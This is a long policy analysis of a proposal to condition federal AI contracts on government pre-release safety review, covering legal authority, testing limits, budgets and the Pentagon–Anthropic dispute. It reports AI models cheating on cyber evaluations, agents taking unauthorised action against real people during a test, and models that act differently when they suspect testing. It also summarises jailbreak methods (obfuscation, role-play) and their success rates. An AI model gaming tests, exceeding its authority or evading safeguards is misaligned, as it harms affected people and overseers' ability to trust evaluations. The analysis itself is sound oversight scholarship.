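In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Each company would have told the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it had under way or planned for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

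No court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act supports this kind of reporting. Critics thought Biden was stretching a law about defence supplies to cover commercial software. The argument for Carson's version is stronger than the argument for Biden's was in 2023, because the Pentagon now uses frontier models in its operations and Carson would limit the reports to cyber and CBRNE risks relevant to national defence. A president might also argue that the power to inspect a company's property includes testing its models, but that would be a much bolder use of the Act than asking for existing test results.

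The law's confidentiality rule could also conflict with the public catalogue of findings that Carson wanted. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government generally cannot publish what the company reports unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The catalogue would therefore have to rely mostly on CAISI's own tests.

Most of the act is temporary, and Congress let it expire on September 30, 2025. The lapse lasted into November, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress extended the act that month to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and in December extended it again to September 30, 2026. The next extension, to December 11, is in the Congressional Record (2026), and Trump signed it on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends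 EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

As of December 5, 2026, the act is in force, but it expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it. That is also the deadline for funding the government. When lawmakers returned on November 30, they had not agreed on how to meet that deadline, but another temporary measure seemed inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A House bill would renew the act until September 30, 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

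If the act lapsed, it would be unclear whether the president could still use the reporting power. The section that creates the power lets the president collect information for two more years after the act ends, but Congress did not include that section among the few it exempted from the expiry date. A developer that received a demand during a lapse could reasonably challenge it. The section on voluntary agreements between the government and industry, however, never expires.

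### Shutting a company out of federal work

No company has a right to a federal contract, but the government cannot bar a company from all federal contracts without a fair procedure. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an official who wants to debar a contractor must give it notice and reasons, and let it respond. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. It is meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, not to punish them.

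Courts also look at what officials do in practice. In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), a company that supplied milk to American bases overseas lost contracts because officials had concluded that it lacked integrity. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government had violated the company's right to due process by not telling it about the finding and giving it a chance to clear its name before it lost more business because of the accusation.

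Carson's condition would probably not count as debarment if an agency applied it to one model in one purchase. Failing to meet a published requirement is an ordinary reason to lose a bid. But if CAISI refused a greenlight for a developer's new model and every agency then dropped the developer's older products too, the developer would lose all its federal business because of one official finding that its conduct or its product is dangerous. A court could reasonably treat that as de facto debarment.

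The government could fix most of this problem by sending the developer its findings, allowing two weeks for a reply and having a different official decide the appeal. Classified evidence would make this harder. Tillipman expects that developers could use ordinary contract challenges to contest the visible terms of a purchase or their exclusion from it, but not necessarily a classified benchmark behind the decision. Someone with a security clearance might have to examine the evidence on the developer's behalf.

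### Free speech and the limits on conditions

Adam Thierer's worry about free speech comes from the rule against prior restraint. Courts are very suspicious of systems that require official permission before publishing, because a censor can suppress something without having to prove it is harmful. Whether the rule applies to AI depends partly on whether releasing a model is speech.

The best precedent for developers is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the code was speech and the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. A model's weights are also less like speech than source code is, because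 programmers can learn an idea by reading code but nobody can learn one by reading billions of numbers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

Supporters' second reply is that CAISI would be testing what a model can do, not what it says. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers is dangerous whatever opinions it expresses. This reply works well for cyberattacks and weapons, but less well for manipulation and influence operations, which Carson suggested as a possible later subject. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the model's words were too persuasive or misleading. Developers that publish their weights, or that design a model to express a point of view, would have the strongest objections.

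If courts treated release as speech, the review would need strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time and then either approve the film or go to court. The censor also had to prove that the film was unprotected. Carson's plan had no deadline and no judicial review, so it would fail that test as written.

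Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a right, even if it did not have to offer the benefit. This limits the government's simplest defence, which is that a contract condition is not a restraint because a developer can turn down the contract and publish. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The justices allowed conditions that define what the government is paying for, but not conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme.

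This distinction is close to the one under the Procurement Act. Testing the model that an agency buys helps define what the government is paying for, but requiring approval for all of a company's releases uses the contract to control something outside it. The government could still win by showing that release is not protected speech or that Congress could require the review directly. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if the government could constitutionally impose the same requirement directly.

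## Whether a government review can identify dangerous models

Carson's condition only makes sense if reviewers can tell which models are too dangerous to release. Government testers have become good at finding out what a model can do, but they are less good at predicting what people will manage to do with it with its safeguards in place. The US government also has not said publicly how much risk it considers unacceptable.

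### What a reviewer does

Reviewers usually start with a version of the model that has few or no safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it. They give it tasks such as breaking into a practice network and record how often it succeeds. They then take the version that customers will get and try to trick it into doing the same things. Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That depends on the model's skill, the effort needed to get around its safeguards, who will have access, and what help a criminal could already get elsewhere.

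CAISI did some of this work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's testers found two new security flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to.

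A high capability score does not settle whether a developer should release a model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's cyber skills are "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level of skill, and it responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily. The model is now on public sale with protections against cyber misuse. A reviewer might have refused to clear it on capability alone but approved it if they trusted the safeguards.

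Capability matters much more when a model can be downloaded. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards after release, so the bar for approving one may be prohibitively high. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

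The reviewer also has to consider which models are already available. AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Refusing to clear a new model protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download one with the same skills, but it might give defenders a few extra months if the new model is well ahead of those available.

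### The British cyber tests

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for offices, network managers and researchers. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and individual machines have automated protection. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login details. Its goal was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them.

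| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. In April, the best model had completed AISI's much easier simulation in only 3 of 10 attempts.

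Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no planted way in. The models ran experiments to test their theories about the systems and built their own tools. This makes the result much better evidence of skill than a high score on known exercises.

The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. A setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, nobody was watching for intruders, and one of Windows' security features was off for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI believed the models could probably do more than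 the test showed, and it did not test how much they would help a human attacker.

A reviewer could therefore tell the government with some confidence that both Astra models can take over a small, hardened network without human help. The tests could not show whether a criminal using the public version could do the same to a bank.

The score also depends on when the testers stop. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so if AISI had ended every run at 40 hours, the model would have succeeded in at most 5 of 11 runs. AISI had already found in other tests that giving a model more computing changes how capable it appears. A review with a short deadline or limited computing could therefore miss a dangerous skill.

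Different tests can also give quite different impressions of the same model. The security testing company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the hardest group, called "Elite". If the government had set its danger threshold at solving an Elite challenge, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it, but the model would have been far above a threshold based on Zero Energy.

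Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. In July AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that exploits a shortcut in the test may look more skilled than it is, so reviewers need to check how it reached its answer.

Testing a model without safeguards can be dangerous. During a routine AISI cyber test in July, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection. Any office that tests every frontier model will need similarly secure facilities, or the review could cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

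### Testing safeguards against weapons requests

On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Carson cited *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025). The study tested safeguards by sending dangerous requests to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The researchers work at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, so they have some commercial interest in finding weak safeguards.

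They wrote 200 requests, 50 on each type of weapon, and took another 180 from the FORTRESS benchmark. Each model received every request in three forms. One was a plain question. Another disguised the wording, for example by swapping letters for numbers, to get past simple filters. The last used Deep Inception, a technique that hides the request inside several layers of role-play. Two people judged whether each of the 11,400 answers was safe.

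On the 200 new requests, the median model gave unsafe answers to 33.8% of plain questions, 51.5% of disguised ones and 86% of those using role-play. Across the whole study, Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers 13% of the time and Mistral Small 94%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave unsafe answers to 27% of plain questions but 84% of those using role-play, so a reviewer who tried only plain questions would have badly overrated its safeguards.

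This is good evidence that in mid-2025 someone without special expertise could get past many models' refusals, but much weaker evidence that the models could help anyone build a weapon. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether a model gave a harmful answer, not whether a person could use that answer to make a working weapon. They counted an answer as unsafe even if it only repeated harmful material from the request. Earlier studies they cite concluded that models added little to a person's ability to make biological weapons, because the main obstacle was practical laboratory skill.

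Mistral Small is also a small model. A model that answers every question but knows little chemistry may be less dangerous than one with expert knowledge that refuses 98% of the time. Carson was right to cite the study as evidence of poor safeguards, but a reviewer could not use it to determine which of the ten models was too dangerous to release.

Kumar and colleagues also acknowledged that they used only text and three kinds of attack, and that their results were a snapshot from the second quarter of 2025. By the time of Carson's letter, the leading developers had released several newer models.

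Newer British results suggest that safeguards have improved but that models' knowledge has become more dangerous. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. AISI also found that models were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. It found that they were helping non-experts with laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them, which reduced the practical obstacle that had reassured earlier researchers.

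Two months later AISI described an automated way to create universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A reviewer can report how long a skilled team took to break a model's safeguards, but a better method may make that number obsolete soon after the model goes on sale.

Counting refusals can also reward models that refuse too much. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on Kumar and colleagues' test but be useless to a vaccine researcher. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November Anthropic recommended measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it accepts harmful ones. It also recommended testing longer conversations, because a model that responds safely to the first message may accept a harmful request by the fifth.

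### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The remaining risk is hardest to judge when the danger is misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk is low through a series of claims that outsiders can examine separately. Two of these claims are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the company's protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe even if a model is severely misaligned and nobody has noticed. This form of argument is close to the safety cases that ARI recommended in April.

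METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the company's methods would show it if the risk were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

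Whether such a model should get a greenlight depends on whether the developer must show that it is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous. Anthropic had not satisfied METR that its model was safe, but the government could not have shown that it was dangerous. Hassett's comparison with drug approval implies that the developer has to prove safety, though Carson did not address the question in his letter.

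METR's access to information also limited what it could conclude. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

METR had much more information for its review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have passed the company's own early-warning threshold. A yes or no on release would not convey both findings, and officials would need the second to prepare for the next model.

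### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI would have to do this kind of work for every large developer. In May 2026, the think tank IFP published an estimate by Weinbaum and Tellis of what the government should spend to prepare for further leaps in AI. They put CAISI's budget at about $15 million a year. Congress provided $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the rest came from a $10 million loan spread over two years. They estimate that each technical employee costs around $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside experts.

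CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, or about 16 a year since the office began two and a half years earlier. It is hard to tell from the total how thorough they were, since an evaluation could be a quick run of existing tests or several weeks of attempts to break a product's security. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models.

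Weinbaum and Tellis considered two larger budgets for CAISI. With $26 million a year, it could run basic tests of new American and foreign models. It would need $84 million to do everything the administration assigned it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Trump asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but his officials had prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Sexton wants $100 million a year for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, had called for the same amount in March, and the original draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill included it, so the figure has support from both parties. It may still be too low for Carson's plan, because Weinbaum and Tellis did not include the cost of deadlines, appeals and formal decisions on whether developers may release their models.

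Most of the money would go to staff. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price cost only about $2,000, but AISI needed five months to build the network. Weinbaum and Tellis expect that a good test can run for many years before needing a major update, which would free staff for other work. That looks optimistic, because Zero Energy can still show whether a weaker model has caught up but can no longer distinguish between the strongest ones.

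Reviewers also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. CAISI would need specialists from other agencies for weapons tests. More money would help it hire, but it competes with companies that pay far more. Weinbaum and Tellis think it would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal civil-service limit. In July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged that neither the government nor private testers were ready to review models before release on a large scale.

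### Misses and false alarms

Even a well-funded office would make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and its test catches 80% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Over five years, it would on average catch eight dangerous models, miss two and wrongly flag nine safe ones, so more than half of the models it flagged would be safe.

The office could change its pass mark or give every flagged model a second test. In the last row below, the second test confirms 90% of the dangerous models and clears 80% of the safe ones.

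| Invented test | Dangerous models caught per year | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Share of all models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 25% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 32% |
| More lenient: catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Original, then a second test of flagged models | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9% |

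If a review wrongly refused a safe model, the developer could lose its federal contracts by releasing the model, or months of sales by holding it back. Alder AI, the invented developer discussed earlier, would lose $700 million by releasing a model after a refusal, or $250 million for each month it waited. Agencies could also lose products they relied on. If one refusal barred the whole company, those would include older models that had passed review.

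When the review misses a dangerous model, the model reaches the public with the government's approval. The contract condition makes this worse because agencies and contractors would be more likely to buy a cleared model and use it in important systems, and they might take fewer precautions with it.

The stricter test has 0.3 fewer misses a year than the original and 2.7 more false alarms. It is worth using if a miss does more than nine times as much damage as a false alarm. That is easy to believe when the missed model could help someone start an epidemic, but less obvious when it makes ordinary hacking somewhat easier.

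Under Carson's plan, though, a stricter test might catch fewer dangerous models. Developers can skip the review if they give up their contracts, and Alder would do so if it thought its chance of refusal was above about 21%. It would submit to the original test, which flags 17% of models, but not to the stricter one, which flags 32%. A law that applied to every developer would avoid this problem.

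Flagging a dangerous model would not necessarily keep it off the market either. The original test would catch 80% of the two dangerous models each year, or 1.6 on average. If developers released half of those, 0.8 would reach the public each year, along with the 0.4 that the test missed, for a total of 1.2.

The second test would cut false alarms from 1.8 to about 0.4 a year, but it would also let a few more dangerous models through. Carson's letter includes no appeal or retest, and these numbers are a good reason to add one, especially if the second test is slower and more thorough.

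Nobody knows the real error rates, because there is no collection of models that everyone agrees are dangerous on which to check the test. A medical laboratory, by comparison, can check a test on blood from patients known to have a disease. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how many of the models are dangerous. If ten of the 20 were dangerous, the original test would catch eight, miss two and wrongly flag one, so eight of its nine flags would be correct.

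### Harms that appear in use

Developers increasingly share Neil Chilson's objection that a laboratory cannot imitate every setting in which people use a model. On December 3 OpenAI said that repeated tests cover only known risks and selected situations, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The company also monitors its models in real use and uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour that these tests miss. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that models often suspect they are being tested, so they may behave differently.

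The objection is strongest for harms that build up over many conversations or depend on who is using the model. A review before release is unlikely to show how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers over a year. The objection is weaker for the dangers Carson put first, because testers can measure directly whether a model can break into a network. Even for these dangers, how people combine a model with other tools may matter. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its attack testing on the released product.

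Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". He wants testing to continue after release, and decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible. This is sensible for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but it would not work for downloadable models. It would also be awkward for agencies, which might have to stop using a product when reviewers changed their minds.

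A short warning helps less with biological risks than with software flaws. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that defenders could begin fixing software with a few weeks' early access to Mythos, while producing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. A 30-day review might find that a model could help someone design a pathogen, but it would not give a country enough time to prepare for one.

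Helen Toner's objection that a review at launch misses internal use has also gained support. Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders, in a letter to Britain's prime minister published on November 30, warned that companies may never sell some of the models they use internally. A review tied to a public launch would not cover those models.

### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers could catch mistakes in both the developers' tests and the government's, but most cannot get the access they need. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs. Researchers without a relationship with a developer often cannot examine its models or training data properly. She thinks CAISI is too close to industry to provide independent scrutiny, and wants a network of independent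 institutes with their own computers and stable funding. METR publishes its findings, but it also has ties to industry, having received computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

In October Anthropic gave METR's researchers access comparable to that of its own employees. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compared them unfavourably with the large teams of examiners at big banks. Six people can still find serious problems in the areas they have time to study, but officials might wrongly assume that the rest of the company has been checked too.

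Wider access also creates a security risk. The group that gained access to Mythos in April reportedly included someone who worked for an outside contractor, and losing control of a version without safeguards would be much more dangerous. This risk is a good reason to choose outside testers carefully, but it doesn't justify relying only on the developer and one government office.

Under Trump's order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for covered models and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from developers. But many of them depend on the Defense Department,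 so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government.

The federation admits that another assessor would add time and expense. If the whole review still had to fit into 30 days, the two groups would either have to test the model at the same time or get about two weeks each.

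## Whether officials could use the review for political ends

Even if the tests were accurate, officials could grant, refuse or delay a greenlight to punish a critic or help a friend. The Trump administration used similar powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February and March it shut the company out of military work after a dispute over contract terms, and in June it forced the company to take two models offline. Neither decision followed a review like the one Carson proposed, but they show how officials treated a supplier that defied them and how they restricted models without a published standard.

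### The contract dispute

The Pentagon had used a government version of Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these bans.

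In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, also said Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute sided with the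 Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

That is a good reason to buy a different model, but the Pentagon went much further. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

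Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", announced that day that no company doing business with the military could do any business with it.

Michael wrote the government's four-page justification three days later. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael told Amodei in an email about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

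### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how much the rulings depended on the wording of the two laws.

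| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to respond | Before the penalty | Afterwards was enough |
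| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Nothing in the record described the company as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. By the summer the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only the claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it could not punish one for criticising it.

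The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had a real security concern. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges held that this could count as "manipulating" the product under the 2018 law. Their test, quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept working with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety.

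Both explanations of the Pentagon's motive have some support. The contract refusal clearly started the dispute, and the government had tolerated Anthropic's views before then. But Michael cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation in his memo, and the timing suggests the publicity made the punishment harsher. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. A Republican president had also nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

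Henderson warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. The ruling could also conflict with a safety review, because CAISI might clear a model on the grounds that its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, and the Pentagon might then treat the same training as a supply-chain risk.

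The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in military work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026). The administration replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

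The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. The designation remains in effect for now.

### The export-control order of June 12

On June 12, two days after Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

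The government thought it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Andy Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Jassy is the chief executive of Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic replied that the risks were no different from those of other models on the market. It objected that one narrow potential jailbreak was not reason enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

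Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, as five Democratic senators recounted in August (U.S. Senate, 2026). The two sides had negotiated privately for 18 days. As Sexton complained, officials never explained why they lifted the order or why they had not restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some observers suspected favouritism, especially after the Pentagon dispute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI", although he thought Anthropic had encouraged such controls by constantly asking for regulation. Dean Ball, Trump's former AI adviser, called the order "baffling". He thought the administration was inconsistent to cut allied governments off from American models while loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China.

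Some evidence also points away from a political motive. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom one source considered more reasonable about Anthropic than Hegseth. On June 26 OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure. The evidence that the process was arbitrary is much stronger than the evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic. But because officials published no reasons, the company and its customers could not tell whether the decision was arbitrary or meant as punishment.

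The administration's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If an attacker could use a jailbreak to access Mythos 5's hacking skills, waiting for a long investigation might have been dangerous. A senior official told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, was "fixing a problem". Urgency could justify acting within hours, but it does not explain why the government still had not given its reasons after lifting the order.

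### What officials kept secret

About a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally, according to Tillipman. The instruction may not have covered every assessment, since the results of CAISI's joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 became public in July. But the report came days before the directive against Anthropic, when comparable results on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would have been most useful to independent readers.

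In a letter released on August 4, the senators asked the administration nine questions and gave it 30 days to answer. They asked what its standards were for restricting a model, which officials made the decision and under what law, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked about changes that officials request informally while mentioning possible export controls. A company might agree to such a request, leaving no government order that anyone could challenge.

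The senators accepted that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns. But Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the current policy "a disaster" in her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). All five senators are Democrats, so they had a political reason to criticise Trump. However, the free-market groups that signed the September letter asking him to publish the voluntary framework also complained about secrecy.

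In that letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers noted that the government would get early access to the most powerful models, and with it "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". They argued that the public needed to be able to oversee how officials used that power, even if companies joined voluntarily.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a review secret. Developers could tune their models to a published test, and attackers could learn from its methods. A description of how to break into a power company would be dangerous no matter who wrote it. Tillipman accepts confidential testing but thinks the government should publish the standard it applies and give companies a meaningful way to challenge a decision. She suggests putting classified details about threats in a separate annex.

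An office could, for example, announce that it will refuse clearance to any model that can take over a defended network without human help. It need not publish the test network. If it then cleared one model that took over the network and refused another that did the same, people could ask why.

### How Carson's safeguards would have worked

Most of the protections against abuse in Carson's letter would have done little for Anthropic in either episode.

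His rule that reviewers recuse themselves during disputes would not have stopped the designation, because the law gave that decision to Hegseth, not to reviewers. A broader rule might have changed the result by giving the decision to someone outside the Pentagon. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the case against it, so another official might well have judged the risk differently.

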